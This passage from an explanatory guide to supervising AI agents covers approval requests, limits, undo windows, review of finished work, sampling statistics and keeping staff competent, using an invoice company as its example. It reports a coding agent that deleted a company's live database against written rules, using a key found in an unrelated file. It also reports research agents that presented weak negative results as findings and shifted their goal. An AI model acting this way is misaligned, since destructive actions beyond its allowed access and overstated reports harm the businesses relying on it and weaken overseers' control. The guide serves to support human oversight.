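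Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This is only a correlation, but it supports designing approval requests to show what the action will change, for example by putting the old account number next to the new one.

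The developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless action without reading it may be sensible. The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding many because people had finished implausibly fast. This guards against careless answers but may have removed some honest ones.

The survey also shows why a company should set its approvals centrally. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much freedom agents got, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1 per cent. If each clerk at the invoice company chose the settings, the protection on a bank account would depend on which clerk was on duty.

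### People push back on plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic. A plan usually comes at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. An action request comes in the middle of the work, and the user may have to work out the effects of a technical step.

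The 39 per cent doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different approach, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many people would notice. Plans may also need changing more often than single actions do. Still, the contrast suggests that people can be attentive when they are asked a question they can answer.

Developers' reasons for stepping in fit this explanation. In the survey, 65 per cent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54 per cent because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. A plan lets people correct the first two problems before the agent starts work.

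But 51 per cent had stepped in because the agent changed more than they asked, which approving a plan can't prevent. Someone who approves a plan to "correct the supplier's address" can't tell from it that the agent will open the record and also decide to remove what looks like a duplicate supplier. Plans therefore work best alongside limits that stop the agent from going beyond them.

### Watching the agents and interrupting them

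Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving actions to watching the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

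Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of supervision. The Decoder took the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may already have been different, when they started, from those who gave up after ten. It is also unclear from the data whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

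Anthropic also used a Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
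| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of Claude Code's stops was to get approval. It most often stopped about the plan, and people most often interrupted it about information it lacked. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

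Baumann and colleagues found far more pushback from users and very few questions from agents. But their count of pushback includes corrections that people made after the agent had finished, so the two sets of figures measure different things. Neither set shows whether agents ask at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It argues that people need to be able to monitor the work and step in effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules. The trial and the survey give separate reasons to doubt that universal approval works, although the trial was also Anthropic's. The argument is weaker outside software, where, as Anthropic notes, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

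The arguments against requiring approval for every action still allow for requiring it for a few important ones. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If that is roughly right, requiring a person's approval only for irreversible actions would produce fewer than one request per 100 actions.

Watching agents has its own weaknesses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control. Watching is also tiring. In the survey, 83 per cent of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those who found it harder to monitor agents alongside other tasks were also somewhat more likely to say they approved code they did not fully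 understand.

### Limits, undo and backups

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, before anyone could stop it. On 24 April 2026 the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the agent for a routine task in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system used for testing. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, found that some login details did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

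The agent deleted the volume using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held PocketOS's live data, including its customers' reservation records. Crane told Aquino (2026), for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that the deletion took nine seconds while he watched.

Crane had already given the agent written safety rules. They prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for one, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Like the instructions in developers' context files, these rules could not stop the agent from running one anyway.

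Approving a plan would probably not have helped, because the agent decided on the deletion only after the login problem appeared. Crane complained that there was no confirmation step before the deletion, and one might have saved the database. But the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and the volume had the same name in the test copy and the live system, so an approver would have needed information that wasn't in the request. Nine seconds is hardly enough for someone watching the agent to read the command, understand it and find the stop button.

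Limits on access would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided. According to Railway, which hosted the data, the key the agent used gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered keys restricted to one project or environment (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a key did not make this choice obvious. A key restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the live volume.

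Railway also let anyone who deleted a volume through its website undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion sent directly by software, as in this case, took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that, after the incident, the company had extended the 48-hour window to deletions sent by software. This gives a person two days to notice and undo a mistake that an agent can make in seconds.

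The backups seemed to be lost too, because the same command had removed them from view. Railway kept separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire. It recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab doesn't say which copies Railway used. The recovery reduced the loss but didn't prevent disruption to Crane's customers, and he was still working to restore service 30 hours after the deletion. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't access them.

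Crane and Railway both had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on the main facts. One incident isn't enough to tell how often agents do this, but narrower access or an undo period would have protected the data even if nobody had been paying attention.

Limits have drawbacks, too. Anthropic describes confining an agent to an isolated environment as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any work that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Limits also don't prevent harm from the actions they allow. An invoice agent that may pay up to the amount on the purchase order can still pay a fraudulent bill that matches a genuine order. And if a limit is too tight for a frequent, legitimate action, a person must approve the exceptions, and approval fatigue returns when there are dozens a day.

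Developers seem to want such controls. Of the 175 who explained what would make them give agents more freedom, 66 per cent wanted agents that got the work right, and 59 per cent asked for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it.

### Approvals for the invoice agents

Suppose the accounts manager required approval for every action. At about six actions per invoice, 95 invoices a day would produce 570 requests, which would take more than two hours to review at 15 seconds each. If suppliers ask for about 20 bank changes a month, roughly one a day, then at the earlier rate of one bad change in 200, only about one request in 114,000 would be dangerous, and nobody would still be reading carefully when it came.

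It makes sense to set the limits first, so that people only have to approve what the limits can't settle. The company's software should enforce what the brief already says about payments, supplier records and emails, and cap each payment at the amount on the purchase order. Two further limits protect against mistakes that get through:

- No agent can delete a record. The software keeps the old version of everything an agent changes, and a nightly copy goes to a system the agents can't reach.
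- A new bank account can't receive money until two working days after a clerk has entered it.

The two-day delay works like Railway's 48 hours. If the company emails the address it already has on file whenever an account changes, the real supplier has time to object. An honest supplier waits two extra days at most, and the company can avoid paying late by asking suppliers to give notice of account changes.

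Only changes to bank details and phone numbers still need approval. If there are 20 of each a month, a clerk will see about two a day, few enough to treat each one as a separate task. The clerk's screen should show the old and new details side by side, along with the message requesting the change. It should also require the name of the person the clerk spoke to on the old number. A dishonest clerk could invent a name, but nobody could approve a change by clicking "OK" out of habit.

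If the clerk can't reach the supplier, both the bank change and the payment wait. The manager can also occasionally add a fake bank change to the queue to check whether the clerk makes the calls.

The daily batch needs no plan approval because the brief already sets out how to handle it, but unusual jobs do need approval. If the agents plan to merge 60 supplier records that look like duplicates, they should first list the pairs and the record they would keep from each. A manager who sees that two firms with similar names belong to a father and daughter who no longer work together can reject the plan in a minute. Once the manager has approved the list, the software should allow only those merges.

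No one at the company needs to watch the agents all day. The manager needs a button to pause each agent, and should test it before relying on it. For problems the manager doesn't see, the software can use the same rule as Claude Code, whose automated check returns control to a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the payment software rejects three payments in a row from the same agent, the agent stops and the manager gets a message. The cause may be only a supplier's price increase, which the manager will also want to know about.

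## Reviewing finished work

Approvals and limits can stop an agent from paying more than the purchase order allows, but they don't show whether the day's payments are correct. Somebody has to examine the finished work, and agents can produce it much faster than people can read it.

At the earlier figures of $4 to match an invoice by hand and $2 to check the match, an agent that does the matching for free cuts the total cost by two-thirds, so the same staff can handle three times as many invoices. A faster agent wouldn't raise that limit, because the staff would already be spending all their time on checking.

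### Where the work piles up

The best records of this come from software companies. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the main version. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

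By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and review changed as a result.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
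| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Changes that a person reviewed with comments also took longer to merge. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merging. This increased to more than 114 hours at the peak and was still more than 73 in 2026. The company caught up by sending fewer changes through that kind of review.

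He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and those who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely than expected to follow them with a fix. The researchers call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of changes that nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. They warn that these measures miss defects not yet noticed, service failures, and code that has become harder to maintain.

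The thinner review may have causes other than overload. Late in the period, the company let AI approve some changes automatically, and reviewers may have had good grounds to trust the AI's comments. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. AI may not explain all of the growth in output either, because developers chose when to adopt it. A stricter comparison with colleagues in the same months reduces the estimated gain from 2.09 times to 1.46 times.

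*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how AI coding tools affect what reaches users. It compares more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 per cent more changes to their code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, which are packaged versions ready for use.

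The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that AI output and human effort at each stage are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount. But they did not measure review. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, so most of the gain had disappeared before a colleague had anything to review. Some of the extra code probably didn't represent extra work, since agents tend to write longer code for the same job. The smaller rise in releases than in pull requests could come from delays in review, testing or deciding what to ship, and developers may also put more changes into each release.

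The number of new apps in app stores mostly rose, but their total use did not. Demirer et al. can't tell whether this is because the extra apps were poor or because people have only so much time for new ones. Their results show that extra drafts don't turn into extra finished products at the same rate. He et al. give better evidence that review in particular came under strain, but only for one company.

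### Research that looked complete

Finished work can still fail an expert's review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model's data has changed since its training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference.

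The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with a script to reproduce every result. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents ran their experiments properly but chose the wrong ones. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped the ideas early, and presented weak negative results as findings. After a few signals failed to detect changes in the data, one agent concluded that no such signal would work, which a grader called "a huge leap". The work could still have passed every check of whether the code ran or the numbers matched the text.

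Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts'.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same failures. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better.

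### An order for the review

Before the agents start, the reviewer should decide how to judge the work, using the same test of completion that the brief gives the agents. A reviewer who waits until the result is on the screen may check only whether it looks reasonable. The agent that failed to build a detector in effect changed its goal to writing a paper that argued the detector was impossible. A test written in advance could have required either a detector that works on real data or a plain report that the attempt had failed. Kirgis and colleagues note that their agents had to produce a paper and had no option to give up, which may have encouraged the switch.

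Programs should then check everything that has a definite right answer. For the invoices, they can add up the lines, compare each payment with the purchase order, look for duplicates, and confirm that every invoice received has been paid, queried or passed to a person. Work that fails goes back to the agents without taking the reviewer's time. The agents should not be able to edit these checks.

Next, a second model can criticise the work. It needs the brief and the source documents as well as the result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, without an outside specification, a model reviewing code checks the code against itself and not against what somebody wanted. Similarly, a model that sees only a payment for 120 boxes at the right unit price cannot detect that the company ordered 100. The reviewer should also ask the model to rank its findings by seriousness, since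 a long unranked list let the research agents treat fatal flaws as minor.

The person still has to judge whether the result serves its purpose, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the company could accept the consequences, because the tests and the model can't. For an invoice batch, this might mean reading the emails to three suppliers in dispute and considering whether those suppliers will still want to do business with the company.

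It is safer for people to form a view before they read the model's criticism. Shi and colleagues' raters caught far fewer of a model's errors after seeing its answers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes research in which expert developers who received AI-written code reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

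Reviewers also can no longer take much reassurance from good writing. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) points out that a long, polished paper used to be a sign of months of work, but AI can now supply the polish with almost no effort. He proposes that reviewers of research mostly ignore the writing. Poor writing can still be a warning, as the two research agents wrote badly enough for the graders to complain.

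### How far to trust a model's review

Yang and colleagues tested review agents on 1,000 changes to public software projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed, half of them before merging and half afterwards. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments for 71.9 per cent of the changes. The rate for a model released about five months earlier was 47.7 per cent. The newer agent found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed.

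Adding the second figure to the human reviewers' half gives 82.1 per cent for people and agent together. That total assumes that people would review as carefully with an agent as without one. He and colleagues' research at one company gives reason to doubt this. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found and doesn't count false alarms.

The agents did up to 25.5 per cent worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code, partly because only 22.8 per cent of those bugs were visible in the change itself, against 46.1 per cent in the public projects. Agents also missed more in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. The invoice company can expect a similar weakness when the answer isn't in the documents, for example when it came up in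 a phone call between the manager and a supplier.

A second model adds less than its score suggests if it misses the same things as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors, 9 per cent get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30 per cent do when they miss the same errors. Earlier evidence suggested that models share more errors with each other than with people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models share more of their errors when both are accurate, and when they come from the same developer or share a base design.

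AI reviewers of scientific papers also repeat one another more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. Adding an AI reviewer to a human one therefore brings nearly as much variety as adding a second human would, but a panel of only AI reviewers brings less variety.

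Having a model from another developer review an AI agent's work probably helps, though the evidence is thin. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its difference from Claude. A cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study has only one author, who could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews. Models may also find planted errors easier to spot than the ones they make naturally.

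A lenient reviewer can give agents an excuse to stop too soon. Both research agents had access to several AI reviewing tools, and both cited the most favourable one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, in their final reports. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), that tool found 40.7 per cent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, about 30 percentage points less than the best system. The company should therefore choose the reviewing model rather than leave the choice to the agents, and test it with known errors before relying on it.

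A model's criticism is more useful than its approval. A specific objection points a person to something they can check, but a report with no objections may mean only that the reviewer missed the same problems as the agent. At the AAAI conference, authors and reviewers received AI-written reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought the reviews had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.

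### Checking a sample

If nobody can read everything, reviewers can check a random sample to estimate how often the agents make mistakes. Factories use *acceptance sampling* in this way, with an inspector examining some items from a batch and accepting or rejecting the whole batch based on the result.

Suppose a clerk checks 299 invoices, picked at random, and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all invoices were wrong, the chance of picking a correct one would be 0.99, and the chance of picking 299 correct ones in a row would be

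0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

or just under 5 per cent. At a higher error rate, such a clean sample would be even less likely. The company can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The sample has to be this large, because 298 correct invoices would leave a chance fractionally over 5 per cent. "95 per cent confidence" means that when the true rate is 1 per cent or more, the method gives false reassurance at most one time in 20.

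The same reasoning works for any sample without errors. The upper limit on the error rate, p, after checking n items is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number checked

| Invoices checked, no errors found | Upper limit | Errors a month at that limit, out of 2,000 |
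|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Checking 299 invoices at $2 each takes about $600 worth of a clerk's time, compared with $4,000 for all 2,000. Spread over the month, the sample is about 14 invoices a day, which the clerk can check before anyone releases the payments. The sample will stop only about 15 per cent of the errors, because it covers 15 per cent of the invoices. Its main use is to show whether the agents need closer checking.

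The manager should decide beforehand what to do if the clerk finds an error. One error in 299 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent. Rejecting the month's work over one error would be harsh, because agents that got only 0.3 per cent of invoices wrong would still have a 41 per cent chance of a sample with no errors. It makes more sense to find the cause and check every invoice it might have affected.

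### What a clean sample can't reveal

The calculation holds only if the clerk notices every error in the sample. If the clerk catches only 60 per cent, 299 clean results support a limit of about 1.7 per cent, and the company would need 498 to bring the limit back to 1 per cent. A larger sample will not reveal forged invoices that look genuine to the clerk.

A sample is also a poor way to find rare, expensive errors. If one of the month's 2,000 invoices is a $30,000 fraud, there is an 85 per cent chance that it isn't in the sample. Sampling is also an impractical way to show that the company can stop phoning suppliers about changes to bank details. The phone call is worth making unless the agents accept fewer than about one bad change in 1,800, a threshold that assumes a much weaker check than the call. Under the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 5,400 changes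 in a row without an error, or more than 22 years at 20 changes a month.

Errors often come in clusters, which an average hides. If the agents misread all ten invoices from one new supplier, the overall error rate is only 0.5 per cent, and the sample has about a one-in-five chance of missing all ten. Checking the first few invoices from every new supplier, as well as every large payment, covers these cases better than a larger random sample.

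A sample of payments will never include an invoice that the agents lost before it reached the payment records, so the company also has to count the invoices that arrive and compare the totals. The agents shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which invoices are in it. A clean sample from September is weak evidence about October if the company has changed the model or the brief, or if a fraudster has found a new trick.

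One-off work has no batch of similar items to sample, so it needs a different approach. A reviewer can still pick 30 figures at random from a long report and trace each to its source. Even if all 30 are right, up to about 10 per cent of the others could be wrong, and the check doesn't test whether the report answers the question.

### What a reviewer signs for

In the software company's records, about half of all pull requests carried a human approval and no comment. Nobody can tell from such a record whether the approver read the change, ran it or only clicked the button. A signature is more useful if it states what the reviewer did, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For a month of invoices, it might read:

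- *Checked.* 299 of September's 2,000 invoices, picked at random by software, against the purchase orders and delivery records. Also every payment over $10,000.
- *Found.* No errors in the sample. One large payment had the wrong date, and I corrected it.
- *Not checked.* Whether the suppliers' documents are genuine. The clerk's calls about bank changes are in a separate record.
- *Decision.* I had the authority to hold these payments, and I released them.

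This is a narrower claim than "the payments are correct", which a reviewer who has read only 299 of 2,000 invoices can't honestly sign. The line about authority matters because a reviewer who can't refuse would take the blame without having control.

A reviewer who signs off on a single piece of work, such as a research report, should understand the argument well enough to defend it and should name any parts they took on trust. Whoever assigns the review has to allow time for this. Kirgis and colleagues found that grading an agent's paper in depth took experts days, which is one reason they studied only two papers.

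## Keeping people competent and moving the boundary

The clerk who samples the invoices can recognise a wrong one because they matched thousands by hand before the company used agents. That knowledge fades, and a clerk hired next year won't have it. The company also needs competent people to decide when the agents have done well enough to need fewer checks.

### The irony of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The machine handles the ordinary cases and leaves a person the rare ones it can't. But people learn to handle rare cases by working through ordinary ones, so they get less practice for the part of the job they still have. The problem grows as the machine improves, because the operator has fewer chances to practice taking over.

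The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in this position when the autopilot disconnected. The same thing happens more slowly with invoices. A clerk who reads every bill learns that one supplier always rounds up its delivery charge, and notices when it doesn't. If the clerk sees only the cases the agents couldn't settle, they never learn what a normal bill looks like.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents do this to the people who oversee them. They cite research linking sustained use of AI with weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of professional skill. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Beginners may never learn the skills needed to take over from an agent. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as relying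 on an agent's plan to tell them what it will do.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop that could make matters worse, though they don't measure it. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely.

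Much of this evidence does not measure lost skill. In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session refused it less often. People don't lose a skill that quickly, and a break might have restored their attention. Lower brain activity during a task may mean only that people put less effort into it. The position paper reports no experiment of its own and describes the evidence about agents as still emerging.

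People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission partway through a plan. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it.

### A test with 54 students

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand work an agent has done for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, and randomly gave each student one of two GPT-4.1 assistants. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

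The students had 50 minutes. Without warning, the researchers then asked the students up to twelve questions about their own code and gave them 20 minutes to add three features, this time with only the chatbot to help.

Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features because they started from better code. When the researchers controlled for the quality of that code, these students did worse.

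The agent also hid differences in ability. Students who knew more about web programming wrote more accurate code with the chatbot, but with the agent, weaker students submitted code as accurate as the stronger students', though they understood less of it. An employer looking only at the finished pages could not have told which students were fit to supervise an agent.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes carefully still scored lower on average than those who wrote their own code. The seven who accepted changes file by file at least some of the time averaged 78 per cent on the questions, while the six who sometimes moved on to the next request without reviewing the changes averaged 62 per cent. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz before the task, which may account for part of this gap.

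Students who used the agent were worse at recalling what their code contained and at explaining what it was for. They were not clearly worse at predicting the effect of changing it, which is probably closest to what a supervisor has to do. The session took about two hours, so the study tested how well students understood one program and can't show whether their skills would fade over a year. It also used GPT-4.1, which was an old model by 2026.

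Students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred an agent for new tasks. A company that wants its staff to keep their skills will therefore have to schedule practice without one.

### What the remedies cost

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list remedies in six groups, most of them adapted from research on other kinds of automation. The invoice company already uses a few, such as planting fake bank changes and having one person prepare payments and another release them. Four others address skill more directly.

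| Remedy | What it protects | Possible cost to the invoice company | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving people between tasks | Attention, and knowledge of more than one step | Slower work for a few days after each move | Swapping one monitoring job for another gives no practice |
| Regular work without AI | The ability to do the step by hand | $200 a month | Ordinary invoices teach little about rare frauds |
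| Writing down a view before seeing the agent's | Independent judgement | An hour a month | Becomes a formality if nobody compares the two answers |
| Training juniors by hand | The supply of future supervisors | About $5,000 a person | The junior may leave |

Working without AI is cheap here because it can replace some of the clerk's existing checks. The clerk already spends $2 worth of time on each of 299 sampled invoices. Matching 100 of them from scratch, without seeing the agents' answers, would cost $4 each, adding $200 a month. This would also test the agents better, since the clerk couldn't just go along with their answers. When the two disagree, the manager finds out which was wrong.

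The company doesn't need everyone to stay in practice. If matching an invoice by hand takes eight minutes, a day's 95 invoices take nearly 13 hours, so two clerks could do the matching if the agents stopped. Their practice invoices would need to include some old or invented forgeries, because 100 everyday invoices may not include a single fraud.

Writing down a view first suits the decisions reserved for the manager. Before opening the agent's summary of a disputed bill, the manager reads the supplier's letter and notes in a line what they would do. At two minutes each, 30 disputes a month take an hour. The notes also provide a record of how often the summary changed the manager's mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge early evidence that people dislike tools designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

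Juniors are the hardest case, because training them costs money now and the benefit comes years later, perhaps to another employer. Suppose a new clerk matches 20 invoices a day by hand for three months. That is about 1,260 invoices and $5,040 of the clerk's time, for work the agents do for almost nothing. A company that compares only this month's figures will skip this training. When the accounts manager retires, the replacement will then have to judge disputes and suspected frauds without ever having handled an ordinary bill.

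The manager can also watch for signs that reviewers are slipping. Reviews may get shorter while approvals stay the same, or a reviewer may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work towards the measure. For example, a clerk whose pay depended on minutes per review could leave the screen open without reading it. It is better to use the figures to decide when someone needs a break or practice.

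### Whether agents should earn their freedom

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that a company may relax its approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They advise developers to adjust an agent's autonomy over time, using records of its performance. They add that the amount of oversight should also depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

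The principle sets no threshold for reliability. Bengio and colleagues also concede that regulation has not yet caught up with agents that are given more freedom as their track record improves.

The opposite complaint, that agents can already do more than people allow and a company that waits for a track record wastes part of what it bought, has some merit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But it also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, so the complaint justifies, at most, giving agents more freedom over execution decisions. Being able to do a task also doesn't mean doing it reliably. An agent that can match any invoice in the folder may still get one in 50 wrong.

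A stronger version of the complaint is that an agent that is never allowed to act can't build up a record. The company can get round this by having the agent decide what it would do while a person does the step as before, and then comparing the two, as with the 100 hand-matched invoices. This is less useful for a step such as emailing suppliers, because nobody learns how a supplier would have answered the agent's unsent email.

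### Changing one step at a time

The manager needs a fixed procedure for moving the boundary, or it will tend to move whenever the team is busy.

1. *Record errors by step.* Each entry gives the step, what went wrong, what it cost, who or what found it, and which model and brief the agent was using. The record also needs the number of times the agent did the step, because four errors in 50 emails and four in 2,000 matches call for different responses.
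2. *Name who may change the boundary.* The accounts manager could widen the agents' freedom on steps that are easy to undo, while the owner decides on anything that affects bank details or the release of money. Anyone, including the newest clerk, should be able to narrow it at once without asking. No agent should be able to widen its own limits.
3. *Widen one step at a time.* The agent first works in parallel with a person, then acts with every result checked, then with a sample checked. If the company frees two steps and changes the model in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in errors.
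4. *Decide in advance what narrows it again.* People are reluctant to bring back a check after they have grown used to doing without it, so the manager should write the conditions down before removing it.

One error in the monthly sample might lead only to a search for its cause, while three or more would bring back full checking. If the agents' true error rate were 0.3 per cent, a sample of 299 would contain three or more errors in about 6 per cent of months, so false alarms would be rare. If the rate were 2 per cent, full checking would return in about 94 per cent of months.

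Other conditions for narrowing the boundary don't need statistics. One fraudulent bank change that reaches the payment software should stop all bank changes until the manager knows how it got there. A clerk missing a planted fake should also narrow the boundary, even if the agents have done nothing wrong, because the check that justified their freedom has weakened. A sudden flood of approval requests should narrow it too. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

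When the model, brief or tools for a step change, people should check that step more closely again, because its track record comes from the old setup. Agents can also change without anyone updating them. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the company approved it. They recommend monitoring that runs independently of the agent's own reports, and they recommend that developers save copies of its memory so that someone can restore an earlier version.

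People can narrow what an agent does in stages, without switching everything off at once. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which Bengio and colleagues describe, has a "containment ladder" that first slows the agent's use of its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down permanently. If the email agent began to annoy suppliers, the manager could first limit it to ten emails a day, then let it write only drafts. Stopping the agent wouldn't repair what it had already done, so somebody would still have to write to the suppliers.

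### How many clean runs are enough

The number of clean runs that would justify dropping a check depends mostly on how much one failure could lose. The rule of three, applied to the error rate at which a check stops paying for itself, puts the number at about

3 × catch rate × loss from one error ÷ price of one check

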